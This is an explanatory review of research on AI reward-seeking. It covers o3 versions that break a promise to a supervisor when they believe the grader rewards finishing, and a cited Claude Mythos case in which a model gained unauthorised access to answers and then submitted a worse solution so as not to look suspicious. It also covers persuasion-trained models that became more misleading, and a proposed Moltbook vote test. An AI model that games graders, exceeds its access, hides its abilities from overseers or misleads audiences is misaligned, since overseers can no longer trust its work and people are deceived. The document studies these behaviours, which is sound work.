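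Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by using a tool it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

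They ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same course of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change. In 14 programming tests, the researchers also taught models that the grader and another authority preferred different styles of code, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less.

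This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue the score over what it believes its developers want. However, it comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't describe the public version of o3. Most of the tasks were also short, and training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. The method cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its values.

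The models also did not have to fake anything to please the grader in the main experiments. They broke a promise because they believed the grader would reward them for it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case closer to counterfeit approval, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, but submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

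### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained the two small models on the winning messages. In the version shown below, these models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims.

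| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

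In the best-known result, the rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading, so winning approval doesn't always require dishonesty. In most other cases, misleading messages became somewhat more common, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

The models had only a simulated audience, so the experiment doesn't show that they preferred one to real people. In one test, what they learned also worked on real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A company could therefore use simulated approval to train a model that wins real approval but also learns some dishonesty.

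### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026, lets AI agents post and vote on one another's posts. Nobody has shown that agents there inflated their own votes because they wanted approval. Suspicious vote totals alone would not prove that they did, because people set up the agents, and an owner who wants attention might tell an agent to collect votes. A person can also run many agents or post through an agent's account.

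Researchers could get clearer evidence by giving agents a task unrelated to popularity, along with a way to add votes to their own posts. They would have to make sure the votes brought no other benefit and that nobody had asked for them. They could then offer each agent a choice between a few votes from people and many from accounts it controlled. An agent that kept choosing its own accounts would show a preference for counterfeit approval. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor El and Zou tested for this preference.
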